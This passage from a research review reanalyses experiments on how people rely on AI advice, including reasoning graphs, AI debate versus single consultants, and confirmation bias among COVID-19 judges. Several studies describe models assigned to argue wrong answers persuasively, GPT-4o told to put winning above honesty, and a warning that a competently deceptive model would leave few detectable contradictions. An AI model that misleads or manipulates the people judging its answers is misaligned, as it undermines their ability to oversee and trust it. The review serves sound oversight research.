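| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Each interactive format did significantly better than plain text, but the interactive formats didn't differ significantly from one another in how many solutions students judged correctly. Most of the improvement may therefore come from colour, summaries and controls rather than the graph.

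Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90 per cent, better than any of the four groups. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the experiment also provides very little evidence about under-trust. The figures for faulty steps are more convincing, because a student can't locate the faulty step just by being suspicious. Zhou and colleagues give the same overall test result for accuracy, faulty steps and response time, which is probably a copying mistake, so the statistics need some caution.

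### Whether this is evidence about confirmation bias

The puzzles in these experiments, such as working out the order of seven objects, contained everything needed to solve them and didn't involve political or moral beliefs that people might have spent years defending. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasoning often involves ambiguity and conflicts between values, which don't break down neatly into steps.

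However, their participants did have a kind of belief, because they had just given an answer. Suppose the right answer is A and the rationale argues for B. Ana first answers A, then switches to B. Ben first answers B and keeps it. Carl first answers C, then switches to B. All three count as over-trusting the AI. Ana and Carl give up their own answers for the model's, which could be automation bias. Ben may accept bad reasoning because it agrees with him, which would be confirmation bias, or he may not read the rationale at all.

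Over-trust could therefore have fallen for different reasons. If the graph made people like Ben notice that the argument for their own answer was faulty, it reduced confirmation bias. But it could also have made people more likely to keep their first answer, whatever it was. Ana would then stay with A and Carl with C, so over-trust would fall. Error correction would rise too, because Ana would end up with the right answer. Under-trust would rise a little as people ignored some good advice. That is roughly what happened on the verbal puzzles, so the published figures are compatible with a stronger bias towards one's first answer.

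The recorded first answers could help decide between these possibilities, but Wang and colleagues report no results broken down by first answer. This omission is common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice, and ten used the traditional approach. The other approaches compare people's first and final decisions, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains.

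Two measures together show how well people tell good AI advice from bad. *Relative self-reliance* is how often people kept their first answer when it was right and the AI was wrong. *Relative AI reliance* is how often they switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. If the graph had raised relative self-reliance and lowered relative AI reliance, that would suggest it made people stick to their own answers. If it had raised both, people would have become better at judging the AI's advice.

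Neither measure includes people like Ben, whose first answer already agreed with the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance in these cases, because the person may have ignored the advice. But a test of confirmation bias has to include them, since it measures whether people judge a bad argument less harshly when it supports their view.

An analysis could include him by taking everyone whose first answer was wrong and who then read a wrong rationale, and comparing those whose answer matched the rationale with those whose answer didn't. If the graph reduces confirmation bias, it should help people like Ben more than people like Carl to reach the right answer. The Graphionale data could offer only weak evidence, though. The 107 people with verbal puzzles read 535 wrong rationales in total. If half their first answers were wrong, and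 one in six of those matched the rationale, there would be about 45 cases like Ben's, or roughly 22 in each format.

Even a clear difference might come from stubbornness rather than confirmation bias. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment designed to distinguish the two. Pathologists made an estimate, received an AI estimate and then gave a final one. Someone who is merely stubborn should give the AI's advice the same weight, or none, whatever it recommends. The pathologists gave more weight to AI advice that agreed with their mistaken estimate, and the paper attributes this to confirmation bias.

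But giving more weight to advice close to your own estimate can be sensible if you don't know your estimate is wrong, just as the believer in the earlier example had good reason to trust a source that agreed with her. Becoming more confident when someone independently reaches the same answer is often reasonable too. These results are therefore clearer evidence of a belief-consistency effect than of confirmation bias.

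A better experiment would control whether the AI agrees with the person. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes such a design for people who use AI to diagnose their own symptoms. The AI's advice either confirms or contradicts the user's first diagnosis, and the experiment measures whether users change that diagnosis, how confident they are and how long they take.

Researchers studying graphs could take people who had given a wrong answer and randomly show them a flawed rationale either for that answer or for a different wrong one. They could then ask which step was faulty, as Zhou and colleagues did. If people found fewer faults in rationales that agreed with them, it would be hard to call that reasonable, since the faults would be equally visible in both kinds. The researchers could then test whether graphs reduced this bias by comparing its size with text and with graphs.

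### Graphs that combine several models

Parulekar and colleagues use graphs to show how far several models agree. Four models each attempt a question three times, and another model turns the 12 attempts into graphs. The system then merges steps that make the same claim. It gives each step a weight:

weight of a step = share of attempts that contain it × average weight of its premises

The weight of a step with no premises is the share of attempts that contain it. If different attempts reach a step from different sets of premises, the formula uses the best-supported set. For example, if eight of the 12 attempts contain a step and its best-supported premises have an average weight of 0.5, the step's weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The reader sees the best-supported reasoning for the majority answer and for its main rival, along with the number of attempts that contained each step.

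Eighteen volunteer graduate students compared this graph with two alternatives: a transcript of a debate between the models, and the 12 original attempts with a count of the votes for each answer. Each student read six questions, two in each format, and had to identify the main reason behind the majority answer and the point where the attempts diverged.

| Format | Comprehension | Median time per question | Median effort (1 to 5) |
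|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus graph | 82% | 3.4 minutes | 2.5 |
| Attempts with votes | 82% | 5.1 minutes | 4 |
| Debate transcript | 79% | 4.4 minutes | 3 |

The graph took significantly less effort than the attempts with votes (p = .015). It also seemed quicker, but that difference could be chance (p = .06). Fourteen of the 18 students said they would prefer the graph in future.

Similar comprehension scores from so few people don't show that the formats are equally good. Each format's score comes from 72 answers, two for each of 36 readings. If all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between graph and debate would run from about −10 to 16 points. The real interval is probably wider, because answers from the same student, or about the same question, tend to be alike.

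The graph may not explain the saving in effort either. Students who saw it had much less to read because they didn't have to go through the 12 original attempts. A short prose summary of the same merged steps might have been just as easy. The students' preference isn't strong evidence of quality, because preferences matched performance badly in the Graphionale experiment.

Parulekar and colleagues made sure that the majority answer was wrong for half the questions, but they didn't ask students whether it was right, so we don't know whether the graph would reduce or increase over-trust. A note that eight of 12 attempts contain a step could easily persuade a reader to accept it, but models can share a mistake. Eight of the 12 attempts got one tax question wrong by confusing a niece with her uncle. The graph kept the reasoning of the four that got it right, so a reader could have found the mistake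 by comparing the two sides.

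## One side or both on unfamiliar questions of fact

Almost nobody has an opinion about which of two sentences better translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" into Lojban, an invented language. A reader therefore has no long-held belief that would make her favour one answer. She may still have a belief about the AI. If she has heard that it is usually right and sees that it chose the first sentence, she will expect that sentence to be correct.

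That expectation is reasonable. If the AI is right three times in four and she knows no Lojban, she should give its answer a probability of 75 per cent. She shows confirmation bias if she then looks for evidence and gives too much weight to whatever supports the AI. Recchia and colleagues, who used the funeral question in an experiment, point out that a judge can hold such a belief before the AI has answered. Someone checking whether a powerful model shares its developers' goals can guess that it will say it does, and may already be inclined to agree.

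### Why an opposing argument might help

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that several biases all come from failing to consider possibilities that conflict with what one currently believes. They tried to get people to consider such possibilities in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Recchia and colleagues cite this work as showing that considering the alternatives can reduce confirmation bias.

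Someone who opposes a border wall can usually think of a case for it if asked, but someone who knows no Lojban would need the AI to write the case for the second sentence. Reading that case might show her where the two answers differ. It would also show her that the AI can argue fluently for a wrong answer, since one of the two must be wrong.

But reading an opposing argument differs from thinking of one, and a reader who can't check either argument may just become less sure. She would then follow the AI less often, whether it is right or wrong.

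### A more hopeful result, reanalysed

Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that people succeeded partly by cross-examining the model. If so, a single AI adviser might be enough, provided people question it well.

Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts and found that, on a test of factual knowledge, people sent an average of 4.5 messages before a correct answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In the original data, accuracy was highest when people sent no messages.

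This suggests a simpler strategy than cross-examination, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest. For example, a nurse might know the answers to 30 questions out of 100 and use a model that gets 60 per cent right on any set of questions. If she answers her 30 and copies the model's answers to the other 70, of which 42 are right, together they score 72 without her judging any arguments. Once the model also knows the 30 answers she knows, she no longer improves the score.

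The message counts don't prove that people used this strategy, because a hard question can cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. The reanalysis also leaves part of the original result unexplained. On a second test, people had five minutes to answer questions about a story that was too long to read in that time. Talking to the model helped there too, but the length of the conversation had no clear relationship with accuracy.

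### Two arguments and a chatbot

In their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few people could answer unaided. They recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban grammar. The AI was GPT-3.5, an older model than the GPT-4 version in their second experiment. It had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

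Everyone first gave a probability for each answer. Half then read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, with a warning that at least one had to contain a mistake. Both groups could then question the chatbot as much as they liked before giving new probabilities. They spent about seven minutes on each question and weren't allowed to look anything up.

People got 55 per cent of the questions right before using the chatbot and 71 per cent afterwards. Their final score was still significantly below the model's own 75 per cent, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers.

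Final accuracy was 73 per cent for those who saw both arguments and 69 per cent for the others. Only the lower figure differs significantly from 75 per cent, but that doesn't show that the two groups differ from each other. The same reasoning applies to the gaps between supporters and opponents. The direct test of whether the arguments increased the gain in accuracy found no significant effect (p = .43), but the experiment could have missed a useful one. If all the answers were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in final accuracy would run from about −2 to 10 percentage points.

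The arguments did make people follow the model less. On average, people moved 1.60 log-odds towards the model's answer without the arguments and 1.07 with them. For someone who starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, a move of 1.07 multiplies the odds by e^1.07, or about 2.9. That raises the probability to 2.9/3.9, or 74 per cent. A move of 1.60 multiplies the odds by about 5, which raises the probability to 83 per cent.

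The people who saw both arguments had a worse *Brier score* than the others (0.376 against 0.329, p = .006), even though 74 looks like the more sensible figure for a model that is right 75 per cent of the time. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between each stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to the model's good record. Both groups were about equally accurate, but people who hadn't seen the arguments were more confident in a model that was usually right. The model's record can't be the full explanation, though. Someone with nothing else to go on would score best by giving the model's answer 75 per cent every time, and 83 per cent would score slightly worse than 74. So either the extra confidence fell mostly on questions the model answered correctly, or the two arguments made some people confident in a wrong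 answer that the model hadn't given, but the averages don't show which.

### When the model was wrong

People who saw both arguments were more often right on the questions the model got wrong (p < .001). Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so another experiment needs to confirm it. The result fits the small overall difference because the model got only a quarter of the questions wrong. A gain of 16 percentage points on those questions, with no change on the rest, would raise overall accuracy by 4 points.

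Across both groups, people reached the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot had originally been wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. The remaining 12 were mostly luck or slips. For example, four people seem to have given the opposite of the answer they meant.

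People would have fewer contradictions to find if the model were more consistent, and Recchia and colleagues warn that they would have hardly any if it were competently deceptive. The experiment also did not identify a type of person who resists wrong answers. Scores on a version of the cognitive reflection test had no significant correlation with accuracy, and skill with numbers had only a weak one (r = 0.25).

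### Looking for evidence online

People have little chance to catch a mistake in seven minutes with a chatbot. In the second experiment, which Recchia and colleagues treat as the main one in the published version of their paper, 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a third. GPT-4 was again right on 75 per cent of the questions. Half the freelancers also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4, but nobody saw an argument for the other answer.

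The list didn't help. People with it got 73 per cent right and people without it got 74 per cent. Experts thought only about 40 per cent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction.

The scores of people without the list also varied little, with a standard deviation of 4 points. Someone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75 per cent, so most of them probably accepted nearly every answer. Ten other people did the research without AI. They averaged 73 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best two got 90 and 88 per cent, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and the worst got 50. The experimenters recruited these ten separately, so the comparison is only suggestive, but seeing the AI's answer might lower the scores of the best researchers and raise those of the worst.

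People were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing research than they had been just after reading it, even when the answer was wrong. Offering the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Research did help somewhat, since it raised people's confidence less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. In the funeral question, for example, GPT-4's explanation translated the opening words of the Lojban sentences as "At the funeral, I", and its list of things to check included those words. A reader could look them up, find that the translation was right and trust the answer more. But both sentences begin with the same words, so checking them can't help anyone choose between the sentences. An argument for the other sentence might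 have drawn attention to the one word that differed.

Misleading questions may also explain the growing confidence. An unbiased person searching the web could make the same mistake as GPT-4, so people who had never seen its answer would also become more confident in the wrong one. Comparing them with people who had seen it, on only the questions GPT-4 got wrong, would help separate the effect of misleading questions from that of biased searching.

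### Debates about ten discoveries

Unlike those two experiments, the ones in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, let one AI system reply to another. They involved 507 people in total. The debates were about ten scientific and technological advances, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, exascale computers, images of black holes and "mirror" molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things.

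Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't developed reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements and rated their confidence. In this example, the specific statements were that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and that it funded research into them and gave up. Next they read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one specific statement, over three turns of up to 100 words each. Finally, they answered the specific question again.

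In the main debate condition, the accuracy of 92 people rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. In the consultancy condition, 80 people questioned a single copy of Claude that had to defend an assigned statement. Their accuracy fell from 51 to 49 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73.

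The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect of debate. Two other groups in the same study also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone, and they gained 11 and 4 points. The first group's low starting score was probably partly bad luck, since the three groups combined started at about 48 per cent. Their combined accuracy rose to about 59 per cent, and a gain of that size among 324 people is still convincing evidence that debate helped. The evidence that it helped more than consultancy is weaker. By a rough calculation, the change in accuracy was 13 points better with debate than with consultancy, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −3 to 28.

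The topics may also have favoured the truth. In all ten, the true general statement was that scientists or engineers had made the advance, and the false one was that they hadn't, so the debater on the true side could point to real machines and dates. In the debate about supersonic flight, one debater cited Concorde, which began passenger service in 1976, and the other had to argue that no reliable supersonic airliner existed. Invented details could be much harder to refute. The researchers also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts verify them.

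Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same advance. After the debate about the 1970s ban, for instance, they might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 51 per cent on the first question, before the debate, and 58 per cent on the second, afterwards. The researchers conclude that the benefit transfers, because 58 per cent is about the same as in the main debate condition. But 58 per cent wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two conditions runs from −15 to 13 points. Debate may have changed people's view of the broader subject or just taught them one fact.

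People who began with the wrong general belief gained the most. In the main debate condition, their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20 to 44 per cent, so most still answered wrongly. Accuracy among people who began with the right belief rose from 62 to 70 per cent, but they had less room to improve. Neither group's gain was significant on its own after correction. People who were less confident before the debate seemed to gain about 4 points more than confident people, but that could easily be chance.

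Confidence after the debate was more informative. Among people in the main debate condition and in the groups that later held discussions, 61 per cent of all answers were right, compared with 75 per cent of those given with confidence of at least 85 out of 100. These confident judges were still overconfident, but keeping only their verdicts would improve accuracy, though it would mean discarding nearly three-quarters of all verdicts. When small groups discussed the question after the debate, they became more confident but no more accurate.

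As judges, language models gained less from debate than people did. With no assigned belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. The stronger models probably already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little and might mislead them.

### Why the conclusions differ

| | Recchia and colleagues' first experiment | The October 2026 debate experiment |
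|---|---|---|
| Arguments | One for each answer, with no replies | Three turns for each answer, with replies |
| Other help | A chatbot that was right on 75% of questions | None |
| Main comparison | People who used the same chatbot without the arguments | The same people before the debate |
| Final accuracy | 73%, against 69% without the arguments | 58%, against 41% before |

The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do. By the measure used in the October experiment, Recchia and colleagues' participants also improved, from 55 to 71 per cent. Debate would almost certainly have failed in the October experiment if the test had been whether people did better than the AI alone. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, was right about 85 per cent of the time before it read any debate. The people who finished at 58 per cent would have done much better by asking a model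 and accepting its answer.

Replies may also matter, because they let each side expose the other's mistakes, which the theory behind debate depends on. But the experiments also used different models, questions and amounts of text, so comparing them can't show how much the replies contributed.

The earliest experiments with human judges mostly used questions about long stories. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns didn't help. Michael and colleagues (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, and their judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with language models as debaters, and also found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because judges agreed with them more often even though they were wrong half the time.

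That last detail accounts for much of debate's apparent advantage. Imagine a judge who accepts 90 per cent of a single adviser's right answers and 70 per cent of its wrong ones, and who gets 70 per cent of questions right after a debate:

| How often the adviser is right | Accuracy with the adviser | Accuracy with debate | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 70% | +10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 70% | −5 points |
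| 90% | 84% | 70% | −14 points |

The judge and the debates are the same in every row. Debate loses its advantage because trusting the adviser becomes a better strategy as the adviser improves. Real judges might become more suspicious if they knew their adviser was wrong half the time, which would make the first row less favourable to debate.

Researchers have good reasons to assign the consultant's answer anyway. Assigning it gives them as many wrong answers to study as right ones, whereas Recchia and colleagues' first experiment included only one wrong answer per person. A consultant assigned a wrong answer also imitates an AI system trying to mislead its judge, the danger debate is meant to address.

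But an experiment in which the consultant must defend an assigned answer can't show whether people who already use a good model would benefit from hearing the other side. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which any such method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern model. The October experiment didn't make that comparison, because its consultant also had to defend an assigned answer, as did the one in Rahman and colleagues' debates about COVID-19.

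Judges' accuracy is more useful when reported separately for right and wrong AI answers than as an overall figure. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared debate with open consultancy, using language models as judges. Debate made the judges more accurate when the stronger model was wrong and less accurate when it was right, with no consistent difference overall. With human judges, Recchia and colleagues found the same benefit when the model was wrong but no matching loss when it was right. If the result with human judges holds up, an opposing argument would be worth the extra reading wherever accepting a wrong answer does serious harm, even if it hardly changes the total number of correct verdicts.

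## Showing both sides to people who already hold a view

Someone who has opposed a border wall for years may skip a good case for one, read it and soon forget it, or remember it and give the same verdict as before. A format that gets her to read the other side may therefore have no effect on her memory or her verdict. No experiment in this section measured reading, memory and verdicts together. Verdicts and opinions changed in some of them, but the two that measured reading and memory found no overall gain from a more elaborate format.

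### Verdicts on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges with existing views, so they surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and picked 68. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. GPT-4o played every debater and consultant, and the researchers instructed it to put winning above complete honesty. It could cite a prepared collection of web pages, which included misinformation supporting the false side. The judges had no access to these sources.

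They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts before and after:

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 | 4.7 points |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about 7 points from debate, but mainstream judges lost more than 7 points from consultancy, while sceptics gained 5. The abstract presents the 15.2 and 4.7 points as improvements from debate, which wrongly suggests that debate helped mainstream judges three times as much as sceptics.

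Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics is not statistically significant (p = 0.2). A caption in the paper gives p < 0.01, but a rough calculation supports p = 0.2, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −4 to 14 points. Rahman and colleagues also tested directly whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs, and the result was not significant (p = 0.13).

The two groups' first answers were almost equally accurate, perhaps because many of the claims had little to do with scepticism. Someone can believe that the virus is man-made and have no opinion on whether flight helped bats to evolve protection against viruses. Mainstream beliefs can also mislead people. A firm believer in masks, for instance, might reject the true claim that cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. A judge's first answer to a claim is therefore a better record of their prior belief about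 it than the group they belong to.

### Consultants who agreed or disagreed with the judge

In about half the consultancies, the consultant happened to defend the answer the judge had already given. The next table gives the percentage of sessions in which the judge finished with the consultant's answer, and the number of sessions of each kind:

| | Consultant agreed with the judge's first answer | Consultant disagreed |
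|---|---|---|
| Consultant was right | 89.6% of 135 | 74.7% of 83 |
| Consultant was wrong | 81.1% of 90 | 50.7% of 140 |

Of the judges who began with the wrong answer, 74.7 per cent ended up with the right one after a consultant argued for it. Only 49.3 per cent of those who began with the right answer kept it when the consultant argued for the wrong one.

Consultants who disagreed with the judge won 133 of 223 sessions (60 per cent), although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement frequently triggered resistance. If confirmation bias had been the main influence on these judges, most of those consultants would have lost.

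Deference to the AI explains the figures better, though not completely. Judges who simply deferred would have given in to right and wrong consultants equally often, but these judges gave in to right ones 24 points more often. They may have recognised the better evidence, or been less sure of their own answers when those answers were wrong. Giving in also isn't necessarily deference, because a judge who has no sources of her own and is shown a series of citations has some reason to change her mind, whoever supplied them.

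The figures for wrong consultants look more like confirmation bias. Judges accepted 81 per cent of wrong cases that supported their initial answer, but only 51 per cent of those that opposed it. However, because each claim could only be true or false, the judges who initially agreed with a wrong case had all begun wrong, and those who disagreed had all begun right. People who begin right probably know more about the subject, which could also explain the gap. Reanalysing the data can't separate bias from knowledge. That would require questions with at least three possible answers, as in the experiment proposed earlier for graphs of AI reasoning.

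Consultants swayed mainstream judges more easily than sceptics. When a consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges abandoned a right answer in 46 of 76 sessions, compared with 25 of 64 for sceptics. Sceptics were also more willing to abandon a wrong answer that the consultant supported (13 of 47 sessions, compared with 4 of 43). Perhaps people who distrust official advice about vaccines also distrust a confident AI. That would have protected them here, because the AI was wrong about half the time, but it would hurt them with an adviser that was usually right.

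### Correcting wrong answers and keeping right ones

Debate beat consultancy almost entirely by protecting answers that were already right. The published percentages are detailed enough to work out what happened to the judges' first answers:

| | Wrong first answers corrected | Right first answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
| Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

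People with a wrong answer were no more likely to change their minds after hearing both sides than after hearing one consultant, who was wrong about half the time. This was also true of confident people. Among judges who were at least 70 per cent sure of a wrong answer, 33 per cent corrected it after a debate and 42 per cent after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

When a single consultant was right and disagreed with the judge, it corrected the judge's mistake 75 per cent of the time, far more often than debate did. If judges reacted to an answer the consultant chose freely as they did to one it was assigned, they would finish right about 84 per cent of the time with a correct consultant and 38 per cent of the time with a wrong one. A consultant that was right in about 70 per cent of cases would then match debate's accuracy of 70.1 per cent. If the consultant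 was right more often than that, debate would lower accuracy on claims like these, though it would still be the safer choice if the consultant might be trying to mislead.

Debate also improved calibration. The judges' Brier score, which is lower when confidence matches accuracy, fell from 0.272 before the debates to 0.231 afterwards. With consultancy it rose from 0.266 to 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every answer 50 per cent confidence. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after a consultancy became 20 points more confident, about twice the increase among those who stayed wrong through a debate. Judges were still overconfident after debates, especially when they said they were more than 80 per cent sure.

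### The same judges, several times over

Rahman and colleagues ran all the consultancies first, then brought back 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing them for thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning. The debate judges had therefore already practised the task. Careful reasoners are also probably harder to talk out of a right answer, which is where debate had its advantage. First answers were only 2 points more accurate in the debates than in the consultancies, so the chosen judges don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19. They may still have been better at judging arguments. Comparing the 51 judges' debates with their own consultancies would remove the effect of choosing them, but not the effect of practice. Random assignment to a format would have avoided both problems.

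The 896 sessions also provide less information than 896 sessions with different judges would. Judges completed an average of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates each, and a gullible judge will tend to be gullible in all of them. If verdicts by the same judge had a correlation of 0.1, the 448 debates would provide about as much information as 250 independent ones. The 95 per cent confidence interval for debate's 10-point lead would then widen from roughly 4 to 16 points to roughly 2 to 18.

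Rahman and colleagues allowed for dependence between sessions when they modelled the effect of beliefs, but not in some of their other tests. For example, mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies, and the reported test statistic for this difference, z = −4.21, is what you get by treating every session as independent. A difference that large would probably still be significant after a correction, but smaller ones in the paper, with p-values just under 0.05, might not be.

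### Models that play the judges

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims using personas based on the human judges. They gave it each person's age, education, politics and other details, along with the person's answers to questions such as whether masks protect against COVID-19. After debates, these persona judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time if the debaters knew the persona and 77.3 per cent if they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8 per cent of the time, about the same as the human judges, who were right 70.1 per cent of the time.

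The persona judges made fewer mistakes than the people they stood in for. That is encouraging for anyone who wants an accurate automatic judge, but a stand-in for a person should make the same mistakes as that person. After debates, the persona judges gave the same verdict as their human counterparts 66.1 per cent of the time. Rahman and colleagues compare this with 50 per cent, which is too low a baseline, because two judges who are right 70 and 78 per cent of the time would agree on about 61 per cent of true-or-false claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. GPT-4o without a persona agreed with the humans slightly more often, at 67.9 per cent. The personas did help in consultancies, where they raised agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 per cent.

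It isn't clear why playing a character made GPT-4o more accurate. The descriptions may have included a few correct answers, since a character who thinks hydroxychloroquine doesn't work has the right answer to a claim about it. But half the human judges were sceptics, whose descriptions would also have contained wrong answers. Until someone explains the gain, persona judges are most useful for choosing which debate set-ups to try on people, and can't show that a set-up reduces people's confirmation bias.

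### Reading the other side

The COVID-19 judges had to write a response in each of three rounds, so they couldn't easily ignore an argument they disliked. People browsing on their own can look at something else. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Experience*, used an eye-tracker to measure how much people did this.

Forty people aged 18 to 34 explored eight topics in a university laboratory, including abortion, universal basic income and whether schools should ban TikTok. For four topics, they used ArgumentSearch, a search engine that puts snippets from web pages in two columns, one for and one against. For the other four, they read a debate between characters invented by GPT-4, each with a profession and a background. The characters spoke in turn, with one argument of up to 200 words per round. Users could edit or replace characters, start new rounds and bookmark arguments.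 The order of the two systems was random.

Shi and colleagues measured what share of a person's attention went to arguments against their own view, with 0.5 meaning an even split. They first adjusted looking time for text length and divided it by the number of characters arguing each side. Suppose a reader spends 60 seconds on three characters who agree with her and 20 seconds on one who doesn't, and their texts are equally long. She scores 0.5 because she spent 20 seconds on each character, even though three-quarters of her reading supported her own view. The measure is good for detecting whether she avoids opposing characters on the screen, but not for finding out how much opposing material she reads. This matters when users can choose the characters, so Shi and colleagues also recorded which sides people chose.

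The opinion-change score was the number of steps a person moved away from their original side on a five-point scale, multiplied by their average confidence before and after. If confidence runs from 1 to 5, someone who moves two steps while their confidence falls from 4 to 2 scores 2 × 3 = 6. Someone who keeps the same opinion but goes from very confident to very unsure scores zero, which seems wrong for a measure of open-mindedness.

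The debate didn't draw significantly more attention to opposing arguments than the two columns did, or move people further from their original opinions. Interviews suggested that this may be partly because the debate contained less material and was easier to read, so people may have spent less time on opposing arguments without being less interested in them. A check for order effects found that opinions moved differently in the two systems (p = .0015). However, the check measured movement towards "yes" or "no", not away from a person's own view, so the difference may only mean that one system's arguments leaned more to one side.

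Debate did seem to help people who scored high on a questionnaire about favouring confirming information. They tended to give opposing arguments less attention, but this tendency was weaker in the debate, which Shi and colleagues call a buffering effect. The finding comes from comparing low, medium and high scorers among only 39 people, so another study would need to confirm it. However, the more people knew about a topic, the less the debate directed their attention to opposing views. The interviews suggested that knowledgeable people lost interest when later rounds offered nothing worthwhile.

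Both systems showed both sides, so the experiment can't measure the effect of doing so. The lack of a difference between the systems could mean that both reduced bias equally or that neither reduced it at all. A third group with an ordinary one-sided chatbot would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

### Remembering the other side

In *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022) tested whether a summary would help people remember arguments they disagreed with. They recruited 212 people with strong views on school uniforms, capital punishment or choosing a baby's sex. Each person read a page of 18 short, human-written comments on a proposal. The comments made three arguments for it and three against, with three comments for each argument.

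One group saw only the comments. The other three also saw a summary that listed two arguments for each side and had a button to reveal one more for each side. A suggestion to read the summary appeared above it. This suggestion was either neutral, chosen at random from several persuasive messages, or matched to the kind of persuasion that seemed most likely to work on that person, based on their questionnaire answers.

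Afterwards, participants saw ten reworded arguments, one at a time, and said whether anyone on the page had made each one. Six of the ten had appeared. Rieger and colleagues scored each person on the five arguments that opposed the person's own view, three of which had appeared. This measure is rough because scores move in steps of 20 percentage points, and someone who answered "yes" every time would get 60 per cent.

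Neither the summary nor the personal suggestion had a detectable effect on memory for opposing arguments. The researchers had planned for enough people to detect a moderate effect, so they could have missed a small one. They also found no confirmation bias in what people remembered, even in the group without a summary, so there was no measurable bias for the summary to reduce. Deans-Browne and colleagues, who used different arguments and a surprise memory test of a different kind, also found no consistent effect of beliefs on memory. If people with strong views remember both sides about equally well, designers of two-sided formats have little to gain from improving memory and would do better to look at how people weigh the arguments they remember.

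### Moving opinions towards the middle

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, used conversations to change opinions on two political questions whose answers can't be marked right or wrong. He aimed to move people toward the middle of a seven-point scale and excluded those who started there.

In the first trial, 811 Americans chatted with GPT-4o for up to six minutes about support for Ukraine. The model knew each person's opinion. It tried to move half of them to the middle option, keeping support at its current level, with different arguments for conservatives and liberals. People in this half therefore heard mainly the case against their own view. The other half talked to a chatbot that Walter calls neutral, although its instructions were to make people feel validated and more confident in their opinion.

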